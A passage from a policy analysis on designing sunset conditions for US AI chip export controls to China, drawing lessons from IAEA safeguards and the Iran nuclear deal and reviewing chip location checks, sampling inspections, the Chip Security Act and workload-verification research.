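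| Whichever comes first | The restriction lapses on the date | The promise is believable, with a small reward for early compliance | The restricted party can simply wait |
| Both together | The restriction continues past the date | Waiting earns nothing without good conduct | A certifier that can't decide makes it indefinite |
| Moving limit | The limit changes by formula and the control stays | It keeps up with technology without repeated votes | It follows product launches and takes no account of conduct |

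## Deciding which conduct counts and who certifies it

If a chip control ends only after a set date has passed and a condition has been met, the sunset clause must describe conduct that someone can check and name who will certify it. The only conduct test in the Iran clause was the IAEA's Broader Conclusion that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, and Iran never came close to passing it.

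### The steps to a Broader Conclusion

A country first needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of every member without nuclear weapons. The government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors check the declaration by weighing and sampling material, sealing containers and installing cameras. They can catch a government that removes uranium from a declared store, but they have little chance of finding a plant it never declared. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run part of a secret weapons programme next to buildings they regularly visited.

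The Additional Protocol, a second agreement, was meant to close that gap. The IAEA's board approved the model text in May 1997 (IAEA 2013). A government that accepts it must also declare the scale of its enrichment-related work, the use of each building near its nuclear sites, the capacity of its uranium mines and some additional trade in nuclear material (Congressional Research Service, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). Inspectors gain access to more places and can take surface swabs there, which a laboratory checks for traces of undeclared work.

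The IAEA then evaluates everything it knows about the country. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* lists three findings that it must reach:

- no sign that declared material has left peaceful use;
- no sign of undeclared production or processing at declared sites;
- no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

While the IAEA is still searching for undeclared activity, it can conclude only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. That search usually takes longest, because inspectors are looking for something that may not exist and have to resolve every anomaly before they can stop.

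Japan and South Korea each waited a little over four years after their additional protocols took effect for the IAEA's Broader Conclusion, and Canada waited about five. South Korea received it despite having admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium. Others waited far longer. The United Arab Emirates has had a protocol since 2010, and *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that it has now received the conclusion for a fourth year, which puts the first around 2023. For 2024, the IAEA reached the Broader Conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, including Morocco for the first time. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the count a year earlier was 74 of 136, with Lesotho, which has no nuclear industry, as the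 new addition.

The IAEA decides every year whether to make this finding, so a country can lose it. Under Annex B, the arms restrictions would have ended with the first report that included the finding, and a later report without it would not have revived them. A chip clause that relies on an annual finding should specify what happens in a year without one.

### Why Iran had little reason to try

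Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The IAEA's criteria refer to countries where the protocol is in force, so Iran would probably have had to ratify it to meet them. The nuclear deal didn't require Iran to seek ratification until October 2023.

If Iran had ratified at once and cooperated as well as Japan did, it might have received the finding in June 2020, since the IAEA normally reports its conclusions to its board around June. Iran would have had to account for its whole nuclear history to end the arms restrictions four months before they expired anyway.

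That history was the other obstacle. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and from June 2020 the IAEA's board passed a series of resolutions calling on Iran to answer the inspectors' questions. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), an assessment the board requested, concluded that three of the sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran.

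### How the inspectors lost the stockpile

After February 2021, Iran blocked the extra monitoring that came with the nuclear deal, but inspectors could still visit declared sites under its safeguards agreement. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors could measure the uranium they were shown, but they lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and could not recover that information on later visits.

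The June 2025 strikes by Israel and the United States ended regular access to the uranium as well. The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the damaged ones, and that the status of the enriched uranium urgently needed attention. Seven months later the agency called the lack of access a "proliferation concern", according to CNA's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026).

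Iran and the United States signed an interim peace accord in June 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the accord gave inspectors access, while Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that Iran had still not told the agency how much of the uranium had survived or where it was. In November the IAEA told its members that Iran had not let inspectors into one enrichment plant or shown them the plant's design, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

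Without access, the IAEA can neither clear Iran nor prove that it has moved the uranium. This situation can last for years, so a conduct clause needs a rule for it. The simplest rule is that inspectors must report the condition as unmet if they have had no access for a stated period, such as 60 days.

### Nuclear conduct as the test for an arms ban

The embargo restricted conventional weapons, but only Iran's nuclear conduct could end it early. Political scientists call this issue linkage. In *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979), the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued that two governments can sometimes settle a pair of issues together when they could settle neither alone, because each side loses on one and gains on the other. This fits the Vienna talks well. Iran gained little from limits on its centrifuges, and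 the United States gained nothing from Iranian tank purchases, but linking the two issues gave each side something to trade. The link also had some logic, since the Council had imposed the embargo because of Iran's nuclear programme, and inspectors can count centrifuges more reliably than rifles on fishing boats.

The drawback was that expiry did not depend on the conduct the embargo restricted. Iranian weapons were reaching the Houthis, but those shipments could not delay expiry. Resolution 2231 asked the Secretary-General to report every six months on how states were carrying it out, including its arms provisions. The Council therefore already had a way to monitor Iran's arms trade, but it gave the reports no effect on the expiry date.

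The drafters could have made the end of the ban on sales to Iran depend on its nuclear conduct, and the end of the ban on Iranian exports depend on a separate test, for example two years without an illicit shipment in the Secretary-General's reports. Iran would have resisted, and Russia and China would probably have backed it. But the export ban covered the trade that did the most damage after 2020, so the United States and Europe had good reason to bargain harder over that ban.

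A chip control raises the same choice. The United States could relax it in return for rare earths or farm purchases, which are easy to count, but it would learn nothing about what China was doing with the chips. That may be acceptable for chips little better than Huawei's. For the most powerful chips, at least one condition should test whether China is using them in the way the United States fears.

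### Five candidate conditions

| Condition | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it serve the control's purpose? | Can China reverse it overnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | Partly, if they know where each chip should be | It protects the control but gives little reason to end it | No, moving many chips takes days or weeks |
| No military use | Hardly at all | Yes, this is the stated purpose | Yes |
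| No training above a compute limit | Partly, because large runs need large sites | Yes, if the aim is to deny a capability | A run can start overnight but takes time to finish |
| Published safety practices | The text, but not whether a company follows it | Only if the aim is to prevent accidents | Yes |
| Acceptance of inspections | Yes | Only through what the inspectors find | Yes, but the inspectors notice at once |

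Making a ban on diversion a condition for ending the control is partly circular, because ending the control would make most diversion legal. The ban makes more sense as a condition for the next batch of chips, or for countries such as Singapore and Malaysia that want easier access for themselves. Diversion also takes a long time to establish. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024, and the case was still open when the remote-access rule was issued in November 2026.

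American officials most often say they want to prevent **military use**. Representative Brian Mast told a hearing in January 2026 that private Chinese companies buy chips "for applications that will ultimately assist militaries of our foreign adversaries". If he is right, a promise by the first buyer gives little assurance, because a company can train a model for ordinary customers and later copy it to an army laboratory within hours, without moving the chips. The IAEA also judges whether a use is peaceful, but it does so largely by accounting for uranium, which can't be copied.

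A **limit on training** is easier to check, because a developer that wants to exceed it needs many chips for some time. The nuclear negotiators worked with a similar idea, called breakout time, meaning how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They sized the limits on centrifuges and uranium to keep it at a year or more, so that other governments could detect a breach and respond. The equivalent for AI is:

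days to reach the limit = limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per day)

At 40% of its peak speed, an H200 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, 29,000 chips would take 100 days to reach a training limit of 10^26 operations. The 100,000 chips that US licences reportedly allow each Chinese company would take 29 days. The 600,000 that were waiting in Hong Kong could reach it in five days if they could all be made to run as one system. A training limit therefore gives useful warning only if there is also a cap on how many chips a developer can use together.

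The limit would also need to fall as algorithms improve. To keep pace with a sixfold annual improvement, it would have to drop to about 3 × 10^24 operations in two years, an amount 29,000 chips could perform in under three days. China would probably demand that American companies accept the same limit, which no American chip bill provides for.

**Published safety practices** are the easiest condition for China to accept and for an outsider to read. But a company can publish a plan to test its models for dangerous abilities and then skip the tests, so the plan is weak evidence on its own. The condition would suit controls meant to prevent accidents, but Washington has justified its chip controls by citing China's military and the technological race.

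**Acceptance of inspections** is the most practical of the five, and BIS has already used it on a small scale with Chinese companies. American officials visit some foreign buyers to check that goods are where they should be. In China, the commerce ministry has to arrange these visits, and it had delayed many of them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a visit for 60 days, BIS would add the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to that company harder. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the stricter Entity List. The ministry began arranging visits, and that December BIS removed about 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing its checks.

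Here, companies earned relief from an American export control through verified conduct. This worked because they wanted the relief, the visits covered only simple questions, and BIS had fixed the deadlines in advance. But the relief was small, and the visits exposed few secrets.

### The conditions in the H200 rule

The H200 rule of January 2026 already attaches conditions to chip sales. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) set them out:

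- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States.
- The sale must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
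- An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States. It must have its headquarters there, no owners from China or other embargoed countries, and no financial ties to the exporter or the user.
- No military, intelligence or blacklisted user may have access to the chips, including over a network.
- The buyer must have procedures for vetting its own customers, and the exporter must submit them to BIS and describe the buyer's physical security.
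- The exporter must name remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- If the buyer sells AI as a service, the exporter must verify a commitment not to transfer model weights without disclosure.

Under the volume cap, China may receive 50 chips if American customers receive 100, which is a third of the combined total. The cap is therefore tighter than Morgan Lewis's description of it as keeping at least half of the supply for the American market. Mayer Brown says the cap is measured in total processing power, while Morgan Lewis says exporters may use either units or processing power. Both methods give the same answer for a single model. But if exporters could pool different models, each B200 sold in the United States, which would otherwise free up no H200s for China, would count as about 2.3 H200s and free up slightly more than one.

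Exporters can use test results and sales records to prove that they meet the conditions on performance and volume before a chip leaves the United States. Compliance with the conditions on users depends on what happens in China afterwards, and BIS relies mostly on the buyer's procedures and the exporter's signature to establish it. Morgan Lewis warns exporters that a buyer's assurances won't protect them if other evidence points to a high probability of a violation. That gives Nvidia a reason to look for such evidence, but it also earns money from the sale. Mayer Brown expected BIS to receive at least $10 million in its 2026 budget to enforce the restrictions on who uses advanced chips and for what. The IAEA spends more than ten times as much on safeguards each year.

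BIS can still refuse an exporter that meets every condition, and a good record by Chinese buyers does not hasten the end of the control. A drafter could keep the testing and volume rules for sales in instalments, but would have to add a clause stating what buyers gain from a good record.

### The "minimum guardrails" from Shenzhen

The AI guardrails that Trump and Xi discussed at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 seem too vague to serve as a condition for ending the controls. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

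The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first commitment would cover a missile-defence system that picks its own targets, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an attack. Both are broader than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

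Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The public accounts mention no training limits, inspections, deadline or certifier, and they do not link the agreement to chip exports. Human involvement would also be a poor condition for easing export controls, because an army can change who approves a strike by altering its software or orders, and a foreign inspector would be unlikely to see either change.

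At an earlier summit, in September, the two governments had agreed on more concrete steps, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, apart from the American use of "super intelligence" and a slight difference over when the next meeting was due. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

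The incident channel could become the start of a sunset condition. If the governments defined a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it, each could track whether the other reported on time. A government could still hide an incident that nobody else noticed, so a good reporting record would build some trust but could not justify selling China the best chips. Trump and Xi have another chance to define these terms in December, when Ng expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

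### BIS or Congress as certifier

BIS is the easiest choice, since it already handles the licences and knows who bought what. But it answers to the president, who may want a particular finding, and Beijing would expect it to find violations whenever Washington wanted leverage. In November 2026 Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room during a dispute over overseas chip sales, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). After the summit Bessent played down their differences and said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". Congress already suspects BIS of overlooking violations when Washington wants a trade deal. House Democrats are seeking records on the Megaspeed investigation, and lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled it (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip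 Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

A 2015 law required the president to certify to Congress every 90 days that Iran was carrying out the nuclear deal and that sanctions relief was proportionate and vital to American security. Trump certified twice, then refused in October 2017, saying the relief was not proportionate, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. Congress then had 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast-track vote, but let the deadline pass. A law that combines a factual test with a judgment about national interest lets the president rely on the judgment when the facts don't support the decision he wants. Congress is better suited to writing the standard than to deciding whether a Chinese company has met it.

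### A joint commission or a new agency

A joint commission would give China a say. The nuclear deal's commission had eight members: Iran, the six powers and the European Union. Most decisions needed consensus, but disputes over access to suspicious sites did not. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request within 14 days, five of the eight members could decide what Iran had to do. The United States, the three European powers and the EU together had those five votes. The whole process could take no more than 24 days.

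If the United States and China were the only members of the commission, either could block a finding. If the restriction continued during a deadlock, the United States could keep it in place by disagreeing, and China would know that before signing. Members from other countries could break the tie, but the obvious candidates, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, are American allies with their own chip industries. China might accept a commission that exchanges data and settles technical questions, but it is unlikely to accept one in which it can be outvoted.

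A new international body would have the best claim to neutrality but would take the longest to build. The IAEA, founded in 1957, needed four decades to gain the powers in the Additional Protocol. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). China has never accepted full IAEA inspections. Like the other four recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, it lets the IAEA monitor only selected civilian facilities, according to the Arms Control Association. To reach a Broader Conclusion about China, an AI agency would therefore need more access than the IAEA has there.

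An international body would also face political pressure. FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that opposed the nuclear deal, accused the IAEA's leaders of avoiding scrutiny of Iran that might have endangered the agreement. The accusation looks weaker after the IAEA board's resolutions from 2020 and its finding against Iran in 2025, but a certifier has reason to hesitate when its report could destroy a deal. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, written with a Russian research centre, warns that growing differences between the United States and Russia have damaged the cooperation that underpins the agency's independence. A body that depends on the Security Council is even more exposed because a single veto can end it, as Russia's did to the UN's expert panel on North Korea in 2024.

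The IAEA's division of labour is easier to copy than its size. Inspectors gather the facts, and a board of 35 governments decides whether to report a country for non-compliance (US Department of Energy, 2021). No member has a veto, so in June 2025 the board could find Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, even though Russia and China voted against.

Until the United States and China agree on a certifier, an American chip law will have to rely on BIS. Congress could reduce the risk of a political finding by having career inspectors report only facts, such as how many of the sold chips they had found and whether anyone had refused them entry. The law would state how many missing chips or refused visits count as a failure. The president could still decline to license a sale for other reasons, but would have to say so publicly and could not alter the inspectors' count.

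## Checking where chips are and what they are used for

Inspectors need a list of the chips sold, and a way to check it, to report how many they found. As of December 2026, they can locate chips fairly well if the owner lets them in or connects the chips to a network. Nobody can yet reliably tell what a large data centre is computing if its owner wants to hide it.

| Method | Stage in December 2026 | What it proves | Access it needs | What it exposes |
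|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Prototypes; Nvidia is building its own version | A chip is within some distance of a known server | A network connection and a way to identify the chip | Rough location |
| Inventory and inspection | In use on a small scale | Particular chips are in a particular building | Entry or a live camera, plus a list of serial numbers | Size and layout of the site |
| Workload records and re-computation | Laboratory tests | A declared job ran as described | Models, data and code, or sensors on the hardware | The developer's main secrets, unless the check is sealed |
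| Permission that expires | Designs only | Nothing about use, but chips stop if nobody renews them | Control of the chip's firmware or design | Who owns which chips |

### Location from signal delay

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. The chip can't be further away than this:

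greatest distance = (round-trip time − processing time) × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip travel time puts the chip at most 150 km away, or about 100 km over ordinary optical fibre, where light moves a third more slowly. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, and the chip took 1 millisecond to sign it. The signal travelled for 5 milliseconds, so the chip is within 750 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, and a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, so the chip is not in China.

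The same reply would not show whether the chip was in Singapore or in one of the data centres across the strait in Malaysia. Thirty kilometres of fibre adds only 0.3 milliseconds, which is hard to distinguish from normal network delays. A slow reply proves even less, because the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the reply. A rule based on this method should therefore require each chip to give at least one fast reply within a set period, and treat silence as a reason to inspect.

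*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. It reports that engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own, starting with its Blackwell chips. Nvidia would run the servers, and it calls the related software for managing data centres "opt-in". A company that plans to divert chips would presumably opt out. Nvidia also earns money from the sales it would be checking, so a sunset clause should give the readings to someone else.

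Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner with an unusually fast private connection could make a chip look closer than it is. This matters if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. A limit based on the speed of light is looser, but no connection can beat it. The verifier still has to know that the servers are trustworthy and that the reply came from the right chip.

The chip's secret key is the weak point in that identification, because Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. They ran a short program on 24 H200s and matched a single run to the right chip 98.8% of the time, or every time if they used the better of two runs. However, the test took about 2.9 seconds, which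 is too long to locate a chip by how quickly it replies. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 km. For now their method can show which chip replied but not where it is, and they have yet to test it on large fleets or on chips that have aged or been moved.

Signal delay also works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it, so it could not have tracked the 600,000 H200s that were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026.

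### Counting chips in a building

Inspectors can find chips that are switched off. Before a visit, the owner sends them the export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. The inspectors then pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the list. BIS's records are a poor starting point because export filings show what a company shipped, which may differ from what is in the building today. BIS requires inventories and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one of its trusted-buyer programmes, but not from buyers generally.

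Checking serial numbers is not enough to confirm that chips are still where they should be. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors were shown dummy servers with copied labels in place of machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment actually runs, and the strongest check is to have a chip sign a challenge in front of the inspector.

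A live video tour costs less than a visit, but AI can now generate convincing fake video. Auditors can make faking harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Another option is to ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If the chips arrive in time, they were probably in the country when the request came. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. But in China, the government would have to let American diplomats collect the chips.

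These methods reveal how many chips a company has and how it connects them, but an inspector who reads labels learns almost nothing about the company's models. The main cost is staff. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS for 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough. They propose letting BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the work, but no such system exists yet.

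### Why 300 checks can be enough

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If they choose chips at random and a fixed share of the fleet is missing, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

If 1% of chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that 300 checks find no missing chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 600,000 chips as for 100,000.

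The number of missing chips matters far more. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance in a fleet of 100,000.

| Chips missing | Share of the fleet | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 2,950 |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 25,900 |

A drafter therefore has to decide how large a loss would matter. One per cent of 600,000 chips is 6,000 H200s, about eight times the amount that triggers BIS's remote-access rule. Those chips would take around 16 months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. One per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000, which would take about eight years to complete the same run. An inspectorate that wants to catch the theft of one server of eight or ten chips would have to check more than a quarter of the fleet, so it should leave thefts of that size to the police.

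The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list, choose the sample themselves and always recognise a fake. If they spotted only half of the fakes, they would need about 600 checks. The checks also need to be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day.

Honest owners will also be missing some listed chips, because they replace chips over time. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, if the official list were a year out of date, 300 checks at an honest site would find at least one chip missing about 74% of the time. A missing chip should therefore start an inquiry with a deadline, and the law should require owners to report replacements promptly.

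Suppose instead that all 300 chips are in place. A data centre that had kept every chip but spent the whole year on a banned military project would be just as likely to get this result as an honest one, so the inspection does not help tell them apart. More checks would not help either, since even a complete count would be the same for both.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a bill that would make some form of location check compulsory. The original May 2025 text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a looser version in March 2026. That version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows a year and requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip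 has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". A late June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) lets the Secretary set different requirements for different regions and companies, and calls for proposed regulations within 270 days. If the one-year and 270-day deadlines survive and the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026, exporters would see draft rules by late September 2027 and have to comply by the end of that year.

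The bill demands less than its reputation as a chip-tracking law suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Commerce could choose among facility inspections, company attestations and signals from the chip. An attestation is only the company's word, so the law could add little to the paperwork that exporters already file. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the good point that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. The sampling calculation fails unless the inspections are a surprise.

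The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Foster has an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with the working prototype and Nvidia's own project. The objection that the technology is untested at scale remains valid, since no published trial covers hundreds of thousands of chips.

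In mid-November, lawmakers were considering adding the Chip Security Act to the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Chip Security Act would cover only the location of chips.

### Two years of the Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case shows how long a suspicion of diversion can last even when investigators have access and help from local police. Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the site and interviewed the chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

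Commerce later paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). EconoTimes had found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and are still investigating the company and six other people (The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful".

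Seventeen months after the inspection, neither government had publicly established whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. Criminal cases are slow partly because prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the delay does not suggest that the company is guilty. American prosecutors have moved faster in other cases. The two departments say they have charged seventeen people in six other smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

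If a two-year chip control had begun when Commerce opened this case, it would have expired or come up for renewal before the question was settled. A clause that withheld relief only after a conviction would therefore rarely withhold it in time. A certifier needs a standard that inspectors can apply within weeks, such as whether the listed chips were in the building and working. The company could still defend itself in court, but it would not receive more chips until it had accounted for the ones it bought.

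### Why centrifuges are easier to judge

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and test the uranium those machines produced. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons generally use about 90%, and a laboratory can tell the difference from a tiny sample. An AI accelerator does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is used to translate a novel or choose missile targets, and it leaves no material for an inspector to test.

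In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell civilian uses from military ones, and by how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and this access exposes more military and commercial secrets when the technology is widely used. They expect agreements to be hardest to reach when a technology has both problems, as AI chips clearly do.

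Centrifuges are also hard to verify, because the same machine can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. The Iran deal limited the number of centrifuges, their sites and their enrichment levels, so inspectors could check compliance without having to judge Iran's intentions. A limit on the size of AI training runs would similarly give inspectors something they could measure.

Sampling would make such a limit easy to enforce if inspectors could tell what a single chip was doing. A 100-day run of 10^26 operations would use 29,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 H200s, so checking nine chips at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. But so far, researchers have tested ways of reading a chip's activity only under laboratory conditions.

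### Records, re-computation and power readings

A check on how chips are used has to establish several facts at once. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the problem into four claims:

- the declared jobs ran as the owner described them;
- those jobs complied with the rules;
- nothing else ran in the declared data centres;
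- no undeclared data centre exists.

A cheat will attack whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the whole system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

**Re-computation** tests the first claim. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks a segment at random, starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the same data and compares the result with the next saved weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes one such protocol. Hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the files, confirm that nobody has altered the records. The recomputed numbers need only match the originals within a small tolerance, because different chips round slightly differently.

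The same sampling rule applies here. If a developer had falsified 1% of the segments, repeating 300 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified segment. For a run divided into 10,000 segments, that means repeating 3% of the work, which would occupy about 870 H200s for 100 days. A large agreement could afford this, but both governments would have to trust whoever owns the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), proofs of training of this kind still require research and development.

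Re-computation also exposes the developer's weights, data and code. One solution is confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip runs an agreed test on encrypted files and releases only a short result, such as pass or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues think current versions of confidential computing are probably hackable. Harack is more hopeful in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools can check compliance without exposing such secrets.

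**Compute accounting** is meant to show that no undeclared jobs ran. For each customer, the auditor multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they were active and the share of peak speed they actually reached, then compares the total with the declared jobs. The share is the hardest of these figures to establish. If 29,000 H200s on a 100-day run reached 45% of their peak instead of the declared 40%, they performed about 1.25 × 10^25 more operations than declared. That difference could hide four runs of 3 × 10^24 operations each, the level to which a training limit might have to fall within two years.

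Power readings could narrow that gap. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on permitted work (idling and running a finished model) so that it would flag anything that departed from it. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. Earlier detectors were trained on examples of forbidden work, and the detection rate of one fell to 43% against a disguise it had not seen.

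The sensor needs no access to the model or the data, which makes this the most promising result so far for two governments that don't trust each other. But Kimpson tested it on a single chip with a small model, and against operators who did not adapt to the detector. The detector also relies on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If the operator contaminates that recording, the detector can later miss training without any sign of a fault. The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 29,000 chips would produce nearly 80,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

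Even a perfect detector of this kind would distinguish training from use but not civilian use from military use, because a model draws current in much the same way whether it answers questions for an army or a bank. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has a similar limit by design. Its method is meant to show that no undeclared job ran on a group of chips, not to check whether the declared jobs comply with any rule.

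Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence: features inside the chip, devices that read network traffic, power sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but the first three will probably remain open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Oxford University, reviews several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about technical and political conditions, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical access can sometimes make up for missing technology. Inspectors allowed to stay in a data centre can learn things that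 remote sensors cannot detect.

Baker and colleagues also argue that checks on how exported chips are used could replace bans on whole countries and let American companies sell more. This kind of sunset clause would need that bargain, but nobody can yet carry out the checks at the necessary scale.

### Large data centres are hard to hide

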